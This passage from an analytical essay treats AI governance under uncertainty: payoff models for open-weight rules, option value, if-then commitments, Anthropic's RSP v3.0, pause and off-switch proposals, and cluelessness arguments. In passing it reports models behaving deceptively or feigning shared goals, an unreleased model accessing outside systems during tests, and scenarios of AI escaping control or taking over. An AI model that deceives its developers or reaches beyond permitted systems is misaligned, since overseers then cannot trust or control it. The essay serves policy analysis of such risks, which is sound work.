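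The objection has little effect on the choice of policy. If RESILIENCE does nothing in the unbounded world, its value there falls from 10 to 0, and RESTRICT overtakes it at *p* = 0.33 instead of 0.375. The change is small because RESTRICT was already the better choice when the unbounded world was likely. The objection would matter more if spending on defences made people complacent and delayed stronger measures. If that did 30 units of harm in the unbounded world, RESILIENCE would also have a sign reversal, and RESTRICT would overtake it at *p* = 0.25.

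### Two national strategies for surviving either outcome

RAND researchers have published two strategies that don't depend on knowing where AI is heading. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race between states that each expect the first to reach AGI to dominate the others permanently. They draw on the Cold War, when neither superpower had much to gain by attacking first once both had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack. Similarly, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

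Deterring Beijing would be useful in a wide range of futures, as long as the danger is a rival state. It would do little about a system that escapes everyone's control.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for resilience. The pentathlon's five races are to develop AGI, adopt AI across the economy, dominate the global AI market, use AI for military power, and manage its large-scale risks. Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal, because people are adding unpredictable agents to already complex and tightly connected systems. A country's success will then depend on its net benefit from AI after subtracting the damage.

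A country that starts using advanced AI later could still overtake an earlier one if it loses less to accidents. In an invented example, one country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI but loses 6 to accidents, for a net gain of 4. Another starts three years later with the same gains but loses only 2, for a net gain of 8. The second country catches up six years after the first began, when each has 24 units, and then moves ahead.

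Jackson thinks resilience matters more as accidents become more severe and spread more easily. That makes resilience a hedge against uncertainty about how dangerous AI will be. But the argument is about futures between radical abundance and human extinction. If a single accident could end the race for everyone, a country couldn't make up the loss by performing better in later years.

### Combining two bets

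A government may also be able to combine policies that aren't robust on their own into a robust package. Michael St. Jules recommends the same approach to donors in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A donor who fears that one project might backfire can look for another that does good in exactly those circumstances, so that funding both is better than funding neither, whether or not the first one backfires.

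RESTRICT and OPEN seem to be an ideal pair, because each gains where the other loses. If *f* is RESTRICT's share and the effects are proportional, the mix yields

bounded world: 20 − 40*f*

unbounded world: −80 + 140*f*

The mix gains in the bounded world only if *f* is below 1/2, and in the unbounded world only if *f* is above 4/7, so no share gains in both. With five ninths RESTRICT and four ninths OPEN, the mix yields −2.2 in both worlds. This removes all uncertainty about the payoff but guarantees the government a loss, while doing nothing would yield 0.

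A mix of two opposed bets can gain in both worlds only if the product of their gains exceeds the product of their losses. Here the product of the gains is 60 × 20 = 1,200 and the product of the losses is 20 × 80 = 1,600, so no mix of RESTRICT and OPEN gains in both. If OPEN lost only 50 in the unbounded world, the product of the losses would be 1,000, and a mix of 7/15 RESTRICT and 8/15 OPEN would gain about 1.3 in each world.

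The expected values also show that no package mixing RESTRICT and OPEN gains in both worlds. A package that did would have a positive expected value at every *p*. But when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.25, RESTRICT and OPEN both have negative expected values, so any average of the two is also negative.

Combining a bet with a robust option works better. A mix of one third RESTRICT and two thirds RESILIENCE yields 0 in the bounded world and +26.7 in the unbounded one. This is the largest share of RESTRICT that avoids a loss in either world, whereas the half-and-half mix that minimised regret accepted a loss of 5. OPEN loses so much in the unbounded world that, on these figures, a government following Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to spread AI cautiously could give it a share of no more than one ninth without risking a loss.

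### When a government can mix policies at all

Many laws are harder to divide than money. A licence that covers only half of a country's developers might achieve nothing, as we saw with the half-and-half mix. One that covers only some regions would work no better, because people can move model weights across borders.

A lottery isn't a hedge either. If the government adopted RESTRICT with probability one third and RESILIENCE otherwise, the average result in the bounded world would be 0. But the country would get only one of the results, which could be a loss of 20.

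Some policies don't compete for the same resources. A licensing law uses little of the money that pays for cyber defences, so a government might adopt both RESTRICT and RESILIENCE in full. If their effects add up, the result is −10 in the bounded world and +70 in the unbounded one. With RESILIENCE in place, the licence is worth adding whenever *p* is above 0.25, rather than above 0.375, as when the government could choose only one. The effects might overlap, since good defences leave less harm for a licence to prevent, and that would raise the threshold again. It therefore helps to check what a robust option and a risky one compete for before treating them as alternatives.

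### Funders who back several worldviews

Charitable funders can divide their money as they like. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky set out a principle for doing so, called **worldview diversification**, for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The funder puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible, even if one of them seems to have the highest expected value.

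One reason to split a budget between the two worlds is that the best projects in any field run out. The charity in the section on expected value could spend its whole budget preparing for the unbounded world, with an expected value of 15, or for the bounded world, with an expected value of 7. If results rise in proportion to spending, it should spend everything on the unbounded world. If they rise with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good, it does best by spending about 82% on the unbounded world and 18% on the bounded one, for a total expected value of about 16.6. The charity would choose this split simply to maximize expected value, without any special attitude to uncertainty.

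Karnofsky's other reasons for dividing the money don't depend on diminishing returns. People with different worldviews might agree to share the money if they had to decide before knowing which of them would control it. A funder that stays active in several fields also keeps the expertise to expand in any of them later.

Sign reversals make the theory harder to apply, because projects funded under one worldview can undo those funded under another. Suppose half of a funder's budget follows a worldview with *p* = 0.9 and half follows one with *p* = 0.05. If each half goes to the policy that is best under its worldview, the funder pays for RESTRICT and OPEN in equal parts, which yields 0 in the bounded world and −10 in the unbounded one. The expected value of that combination is −9 under the first worldview and −0.5 under the second. Putting the whole budget into RESILIENCE instead has an expected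 value of 10 under both.

The deal is therefore an improvement by the standards of both worldviews, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind about AI. Two separate charities could make the same deal, though each would need some assurance that the other would keep to it.

### What robustness costs

A robust option is rarely the best choice for somebody willing to state a probability. At *p* = 0.5, RESTRICT has an expected value of 20 and RESILIENCE 10, so choosing RESILIENCE gives up 10 units. The table shows how this loss changes with *p*, for RESILIENCE and for the mix of one third RESTRICT and two thirds RESILIENCE.

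| Credence *p* | Best option and its expected value | Given up by choosing RESILIENCE | Given up by choosing the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | OPEN, 15 | 5 | 13.7 |
| 0.2 | RESILIENCE, 10 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | RESTRICT, 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | RESTRICT, 52 | 42 | 28 |

Someone who won't state a probability can't tell which row applies, but can still work out the most they could lose by choosing RESILIENCE. That maximum is 50 units, when *p* = 1, and it equals the option's largest regret.

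The protection RESILIENCE offers is more worthwhile in some cases than in others. At *p* = 0.05, a government that chooses it over OPEN gives up 5 units to avoid a one in twenty chance of losing 80. At *p* = 0.5, a government that chooses it over RESTRICT gives up 10 units to avoid an even chance of losing 20. A country that could easily recover from a loss of 20 would do better to accept that risk than to give up 10 units to avoid it.

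## Putting a price on reversibility and on waiting

The comparisons so far assume that a government chooses once and keeps its choice. In practice it can often change a policy when it learns more, though some policies are much easier to change than others. **Option value** is the value of being able to make such a change later. It can make a policy the better choice even if it looks worse on today's probabilities.

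### What knowing the ceiling would be worth

At *p* = 0.3, the best the government can do without more information is RESILIENCE, with an expected value of 10. Now imagine an infallible forecaster who offers to reveal which world is coming before the government chooses. If the answer is "bounded", the government picks OPEN and gets 20. If it is "unbounded", the government picks RESTRICT and gets 60. Before it hears the answer, it can therefore expect

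0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32

The forecast is worth up to 32 − 10 = 22 units, more than twice what the best policy is worth without it. Decision theorists call this the *value of perfect information*. It peaks at 25 when *p* = 0.375, where RESILIENCE and RESTRICT are equally good. It is only 7 at *p* = 0.05 and 4 at *p* = 0.9, because the forecast probably wouldn't change the government's choice.

Real evidence is fallible, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. Suppose a study identifies the right world 80% of the time, whichever world it is. If it reports "unbounded", *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.63 and the government chooses RESTRICT. If it reports "bounded", *p* falls to just under 0.10, barely low enough for OPEN. The expected value with the study is 18, so the study is worth 8 units instead of 22.

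### How economists came to price flexibility

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the theory for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the simplest case. Somebody must choose between developing a piece of land now, which can't be undone, and preserving it, which leaves the option of developing it later, when people know more about what each use is worth.

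Analysts used to replace the uncertain future benefits with their averages and compare the totals. Fisher admits that he was one of them. This shortcut treats the later decision as if someone had to make it today, so it undervalues preservation. Someone who waits will choose the better use after learning which it is. The option value is the difference:

average of the best later results − best of the average later results

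It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investment. In a simple example, a factory costs 1,000 to build and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for 100 today. From next year on, the price will be either 150 or 50, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now brings in 1,100 on average in today's money, for a profit of 100, so by an ordinary calculation the firm should build. But a firm that waits a year will build only if the price goes up, and will then make 650. A half chance of 650 a year from now is worth 295 today, so waiting is worth 195 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

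Fisher shows that the two theories are mathematically the same. Waiting has value only because the chooser will learn something and can still act on it.

### The open-weight rule in two periods

We can apply this to the open-weight rule by dividing its life into halves and splitting every payoff evenly between them. At the midpoint, the government learns which world it is in and can change its policy. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that starts with OPEN is stuck with the consequences.

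| Starting policy | Bounded world | Unbounded world | Expected value at *p* = 0.05 | Expected value at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN, with no way back | 20 | −80 | 15 | −10 |
| RESILIENCE, then the best policy | 15 | 35 | 16 | 21 |
| RESTRICT, then the best policy | 0 | 60 | 3 | 18 |

RESILIENCE yields 5 in the first half. If the world turns out to be bounded, the government switches to OPEN and gains another 10. If it is unbounded, the government switches to RESTRICT and gains another 30.

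At *p* = 0.05, this changes which option is best. OPEN was the best single choice, worth 15 units compared with 10 for RESILIENCE. It is still worth 15, but starting with RESILIENCE is now worth 16.

In the first half, RESILIENCE yields 5, while OPEN would yield 7.5 on average. By choosing RESILIENCE, the government gives up 2.5 units. This is its **reversibility premium**, the expected value given up now to keep the ability to change course. In the second half, choosing after the answer arrives yields 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11 on average, while the best choice without the answer would yield 7.5. The difference of 3.5 is the option value, which is more than the premium.

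OPEN now wins only when the credence is below about 0.04, down from 0.10. The break-even credence between RESILIENCE and RESTRICT stays at 0.375, because the government can abandon either policy at the midpoint.

These results depend on when the government learns the ceiling. If it learned only nine tenths of the way through, OPEN would be the better policy at any *p* below 0.087, almost the same threshold as when the government could never change policy.

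They also depend on what produces the answer. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed the information would arrive whether or not anybody developed the land. That seems a fair assumption about the capability ceiling, because the leading companies will find out how far AI can go whether or not anyone publishes weights. It is less plausible for other unknowns, such as how much harm criminals can do with open models, where the best evidence may come from releasing some.

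### When waiting is the step that can't be undone

A later choice is valuable only if the government will be able to make it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from the investment literature that making decisions in stages doesn't automatically create an option. The decision-maker also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision still to make.

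The two-period example assumed that a licence introduced at the midpoint would work as well as one introduced at the start. Suppose instead that developers publish dangerous models during the first half, so a late licence achieves nothing. In the unbounded world, a government that started with RESILIENCE can then do no better than continue with it, for a total of 10 instead of 35. At *p* = 0.3, the value of starting with RESILIENCE drops from 21 to 13.5. Starting with RESTRICT is still worth 18, so it is now the better choice.

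But laws can be hard to reverse too. Companies that hold licences may lobby to keep a system that shuts out competitors, and the licensing office's staff have their own reasons to keep it open. If the government repeals the licence only half the time in the bounded world, starting with RESTRICT yields −10 there on average instead of 0. Its overall expected value falls to 11, which makes RESILIENCE the best choice again.

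| Assumption, at *p* = 0.3 | RESILIENCE first | RESTRICT first |
|---|---|---|
| The government can introduce or repeal a licence at the midpoint | 21 | 18 |
| A late licence is worthless | 13.5 | 18 |
| A late licence is worthless, and repeal succeeds only half the time | 13.5 | 11 |

Both sides of the open-weight debate can therefore claim to be keeping options open, one because it fears losing control of the models and the other because it fears being stuck with the law. The advice to stay flexible doesn't settle which side is right. To decide, the government has to estimate how likely a licence is to work if introduced late, and how likely the government is to repeal one introduced early.

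### Waiting when a rival won't

A rival can destroy the value of waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to AGI in which the winner gains nearly everything and a disaster hits everyone. A simplified version shows why the shared danger doesn't deter either side. Two rivals can each deploy a system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each would lose 1,000. If the system works, whoever deployed it gains 60 and the other gets nothing. The expected value of deploying is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −46, while the expected value of waiting as the rival deploys is −100. Each therefore prefers deploying to letting the other deploy, although both would be better off if neither did.

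Even if the catastrophe is ten times worse, deploying is still 54 units better than not deploying (−946 against −1,000). The risk is the same whichever of them deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop the race.

The result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can hold if the risk exceeds the advantage of being first. For a race already under way, Tan would make developers liable for unsafe deployment or have the winner share the prize. The option values in the open-weight example are for society as a whole, and a single company or country in such a race may gain none of that value.

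### Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have also asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful after people have come to depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. A sector should switch once

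gain from using the new technology now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss from being stuck

Each year without a disaster gives people more reason to think the technology is safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%, and if it is dangerous, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and to speed up adoption as confidence grows. If half the sectors that adopt can't go back, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

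When the technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. The model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. And if the benefits grow fast enough, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. This result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

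The model suits a bounded world better than an unbounded one because it requires the technology's rate of improvement to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. Otherwise, the benefits would add up to infinity. Acemoglu and Lensman also warn that nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger without using the technology. The economist Joshua Gans challenges this assumption, which he calls "lab learning", in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his own model, people learn by using AI, and the more widely they use it in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

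In an invented two-period example, full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage of 30 per period. Both periods count equally. With a 35% chance that AI is harmful, the average result of adopting it for one period is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt it. But if adoption is reversible, a planner who adopts fully in the first period learns whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is. The second period is then worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 on average, which brings the total to +6. Adopting AI in the first period is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 50%, compared with 33% without learning.

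If adoption is irreversible, the best course is to start with partial adoption. With a 35% chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn from use would adopt nothing, but the prospect of learning raises the best starting level to about 46% of full adoption. With a 30% chance, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt fully, but the prospect of learning lowers the best starting level to about 58%.

Whether to hurry or wait therefore depends on where the evidence comes from. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs but less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI, as in schools and on social media. If testing could reveal most of the danger of open-weight models, that would favour delay. Otherwise, there would be a case for releasing something, but a much weaker one than for ordinary software because nobody can withdraw the weights.

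A limited trial can provide evidence from use without a commitment to full adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must be tested on a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator approves the system or has it withdrawn. Their example of a limited release is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected users in April 2026. A government could apply the same idea to open weights by requiring developers to offer a model through their own servers for some months before publishing the weights. The trial wouldn't show what people do once they can remove the safeguards, unless testers also received copies they could alter.

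### What a pause has to achieve

A pause delays AI development, so it is worthwhile only if people use the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how far AI development falls behind schedule. In the scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without safety research. To meet the cap, that research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. This would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, and the limit on delay allows 30 months in total for all work.

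Both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. One way to keep both is to put all computing power into safety first and then develop the more capable models at the usual pace. Because the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, the company can later do its planned capability research with a smaller share of that power and use the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

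Gan also weighs an early pause against a late one. Safety research may be more productive later, which is partly why Bostrom advises pausing once the system exists. But a late pause can't undo harm from models the company has already run.

### Promising in advance to change course

An **if-then commitment** is a promise to take a specified precaution if AI reaches a specified capability, called a *tripwire*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. If a model could do this, its developer must make sure that users can't get this help and that terrorists can't steal the weights. The developer must delay the model until both safeguards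 are in place.

People who disagree about *p* can agree on such a rule, because those who expect dangerous AI soon expect the precautions to start soon, while those who think it will never come expect to pay for little more than some tests. Karnofsky suggests that the debate about open models could likewise shift from whether they are good or bad to which capabilities should rule out publication.

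In the open-weight example, a perfect tripwire would leave harmless models free and stop dangerous ones before anyone published them. The rule would yield 20 in the bounded world and 60 in the unbounded one, which at *p* = 0.3 is the same 32 units as with the infallible forecaster. But if the tests miss the dangerous capability, the result in the unbounded world is −80. Let *m* be the chance of such a miss. The rule's expected value is then

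32 − 42*m*

This exceeds the 21 units from starting with RESILIENCE only if *m* is below about 26%. False alarms reduce it further, because each one leads to a licence in a world that would have done better without one.

Developers can lower *m* by starting precautions when tests show a model getting close to the tripwire, though this makes false alarms more likely. Karnofsky accepts that tests will probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability, since a model may do better with different prompts, more training or extra tools.

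Experience since then suggests that it is harder to tell when a tripwire has been crossed than the designers hoped. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reports that its models have come close to some thresholds but that it can't tell whether they have crossed them. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

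In the unclear cases, the company took the precautions anyway. One purpose of the policy had been to persuade other companies and governments to do the same, but the company's doubts weakened its argument.

People can also pass a tripwire without treating it as one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, and that development has continued. This is a reason to write triggers down early, before people get used to each new capability. It may also show that some of the 2020 triggers would have been badly chosen.

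### How the developers' promises weakened

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic kept its existing protections but dropped the commitment to pause. It turned some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and its own plans into nonbinding public goals.

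Anthropic reasons, much as in Tan's model, that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and the risk would remain. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, mostly accept this argument. They add that a footnote in the earlier policy, which many readers seem to have missed, already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't taking similar ones. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, quoted in Fortune (2025), under which the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

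The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could have led to expensive safeguards or a pause. A company has a conflict of interest when it both decides whether a threshold has been reached and pays for the response. Outside testers would reduce that conflict, but the new policy requires outside review of the company's risk reports only in certain circumstances.

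Opinions differ on how much the change matters. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the original aim was to get companies to work urgently on safeguards, which doesn't require an unbreakable promise. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such promises from AI developers.

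In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests, and that the company was strengthening its safeguards and rewriting its safety framework. The pause shows that a leading developer can hold back an important project, but OpenAI was also free to decide when to resume.

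For a government, a voluntary if-then commitment is therefore a weak substitute for the licence in the example. A company is most tempted to abandon its promise when the race is close and the models are powerful, which is when RESTRICT would do the most good. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep the risk low and that regulation would have to follow.

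### Choosing what to watch

Governments can also choose indicators that prompt a review of a law without fixing the response in advance. Sullivan and Feldman likewise want Washington to track signs of which world is arriving. Regular reviews removed most of the failures in the California water agency's plan.

A useful indicator has to behave differently in the two worlds. The length of the tasks that AI can complete is a weak indicator because it could rise quickly for years in both worlds before reaching a ceiling in the bounded one. Suppose such a rise has an 80% chance of occurring in the unbounded world and a 60% chance in the bounded one. Seeing it would move *p* from 0.3 to 0.36. RESILIENCE would still have the highest expected value of the three original policies, so the government would have no reason to change policy.

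### Building the power to stop before deciding to use it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, proposes that governments build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development. They would build it before anybody agrees to stop. A government that isn't convinced of the danger could still want this capacity, so that it could stop development later if it chose to.

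In the two-period example with *p* = 0.3, if a late licence is worthless, the government's best choice is to start with RESTRICT, which is worth 18. If preparation makes a late licence fully effective, starting with RESILIENCE is worth 21. The government should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3 units for that preparation, even though it may never use it. The limit rises to 7.5 if repeal succeeds only half the time, because the best choice without preparation is then RESILIENCE, at 13.5. At *p* = 0.05 the limit is only 1, because preparation raises the best available value from 15, under OPEN, to 16.

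The capacity to stop is useless if nobody uses it in time. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends an international agreement to stop once AI crosses certain red lines. A commenter objected that this amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. Preparation answers only part of that objection. Governments can set up the monitoring of AI training chips that a halt needs in advance, but a halt also needs leaders willing to give up an advantage when it looks largest.

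Governments may also misuse the power to stop AI development or keep it long after the danger has passed. If the world is bounded, a monitoring system built for an emergency could become a permanent way for officials to control who may develop AI. The more effective this power, the more harm such misuse can do, so estimates of its cost should include legal limits on its use.

The usual safeguard is a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the restriction then have to win a vote to keep it. In the version of the example where a late licence is worthless, starting with RESTRICT beats starting with RESILIENCE if the chance of repeal in the bounded world is above about 68%. A sunset clause that raised that chance from 50% to, say, 75% would therefore make RESTRICT the better starting policy.

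But legislatures often renew such laws. The US Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and made most of them permanent in 2006. A sunset clause can also fail in the opposite way, by letting a licence lapse in the unbounded world because legislators were deadlocked or busy.

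## Deciding when no probability seems justified

An official who can say only that *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.6 still has to choose a policy. Maximin and minimax regret don't require *p*, but they would give the same answer if the range were 0.5 to 0.99. Philosophers have developed a method that uses the range, but several options often remain after applying it. Some philosophers argue that it rules out no options for people who care about every consequence of their actions.

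### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. Stopping to help changes which other people the two of them delay on the way home. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds means that they conceive a different child, whose whole life counts among the consequences of stopping. Such effects spread through the generations and almost certainly outweigh the help itself. The actual effects don't cancel out, because the sum of many independent random effects tends to move further from zero as their number grows. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that stopping will turn out better than walking on.

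Greaves thinks this *simple cluelessness* is harmless. For every story in which stopping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. The person should give both stories the same probability, so the stories don't change the difference in expected value between stopping and walking on. The person can therefore decide by the effects they can foresee.

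**Complex cluelessness** is more serious. It arises when someone has specific reasons to think an action's indirect effects will be good, specific reasons to think they will be bad, and no justified way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The usual estimate of its value counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving a child also increases the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign-funded nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to give them equal weight.

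### A range of probabilities instead of one

Greaves suggests modelling this state of mind with an **imprecise credence**, a set that contains every probability the evidence allows. One option then beats another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. For the open-weight rule, checking the two ends of the range is enough, because each expected value is linear in *p*.

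| Option | Expected value at *p* = 0.05 | Expected value at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | −16 | +28 |
| OPEN | +15 | −40 |
| RESILIENCE | +10 | +10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

None of the three policies beats another, because the ranking of each pair reverses somewhere in the range, but RESILIENCE beats doing nothing. Under the most common version of the rule, *maximality*, people may choose any option that no other option beats, so the government may adopt any of the three policies but must not do nothing.

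Even that modest result depends on knowing the payoff of RESILIENCE. If the payoff could be anything from −5 to +15, perhaps because spending on defences might make people complacent, RESILIENCE no longer beats doing nothing, and the government may choose any option.

Two options are not equally good just because neither is better overall. If they were equally good, slightly improving one would make it the better option. But if RESILIENCE were worth 11 instead of 10, OPEN would still be better at *p* = 0.05 and worse at *p* = 0.6, so neither would be better overall.

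Evidence can settle which policy is best without narrowing the range of probabilities to anything near a single number. RESILIENCE would beat every other policy if the evidence allowed only values from 0.11 to 0.37, and RESTRICT would if it allowed only values from 0.4 to 0.6. No policy is best across the official's whole range because it includes both break-even credences, 0.10 and 0.375.

Greaves also considers two alternatives to maximality. A stricter rule permits an option only if it is best under every probability in the set, so the government would do wrong whatever it chose. The other view holds that it is indeterminate whether a policy is permissible when it is best under some of the probabilities but not others. She finds this last view the most promising because it would explain why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. Having to choose arbitrarily doesn't seem to explain the discomfort,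 since people don't agonise over two equally good options.

*Maximal Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, argues that maximality seems to conflict with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. If the indirect effects of donations matter most and nobody can estimate them, a donor may be unable to show that one charity is better than another.

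### The unawareness argument

In a 2025 sequence of posts, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extended this reasoning to all actions. His argument rests on **unawareness**: not having thought of some possible outcomes, or grasping them only coarsely. For example, someone may list "AI takes over" as a possibility but have little idea what the world would then be like.

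The argument applies to *impartial altruism*, which judges actions by their total consequences for everyone, everywhere and for all time. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises:

1. **Normative.** To justify preferring action A to action B on these grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A follows a sensible rule of thumb.
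2. **Conceptual.** If people understand the consequences coarsely enough, they have no reason to expect their idealised selves to rank A above B, below it or level with it. They should neither give each action a precise expected value nor always force themselves to make a best guess.
3. **Empirical.** People's understanding of any two actions' total consequences really is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds. People can still act for other reasons, such as keeping a promise, being honest or showing compassion.

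The empirical premise is the boldest. DiGiovanni supports it partly by noting that people don't discover considerations at random. They may notice the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the considerations they have thought of may be a poor sample of those that matter. He also thinks effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that make a seemingly good project look bad.

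That record is open to dispute. *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?*, a question put to DiGiovanni online in July 2026, asks for a case in which people were confident that an action was good until they learned something that made them confident it was bad. The questioner found DiGiovanni's examples unclear. DiGiovanni had suggested that early efforts to warn people about AI seemed robustly good at the time, but the questioner guessed that most people involved had thought the efforts might do harm. If so, what they learned later changed their estimates without overturning a confident belief that the efforts were good.

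### How one estimate can reverse the result

DiGiovanni's sequence applies the argument to a programme of AI safety research. The programme changes the probabilities of four long-run futures, and each future has a value in arbitrary units. DiGiovanni calls the ranges of estimates wild guesses. One set of figures from within those ranges gives the following result:

| Future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
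|---|---|---|---|
| AI permanently imposes its own values | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Well-meaning people permanently impose theirs | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent people permanently impose theirs | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect** | | | **+0.0058** |

If the value of a future under well-meaning people drops from 2.0 to 0.2, the net effect falls to −0.0122. The programme still reduces the chance of an AI takeover by the same amount, but it now replaces a future worth 0.7 with futures worth less. DiGiovanni thinks the lower value is possible because people might cooperate less than AI systems, or reflect less before fixing their values for good.

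The result can also change sign even when the values stay fixed. In another version, the programme cuts the chance of an AI takeover by 0.2 percentage points. If all of that probability goes to the future under well-meaning people, the net effect is +0.0010. If only a fifth goes there and the rest goes to "anything else", the net effect is −0.0003.

The example depends heavily on the value of 0.7 assigned to the future under AI. With that figure, the programme does good only if the future under well-meaning people is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much. Someone who thinks a world under a rogue AI would be worth nothing can replace 0.7 with 0, and the programme then does good in both versions of the table. That person might still accept the argument, but would need a different example to be persuaded.

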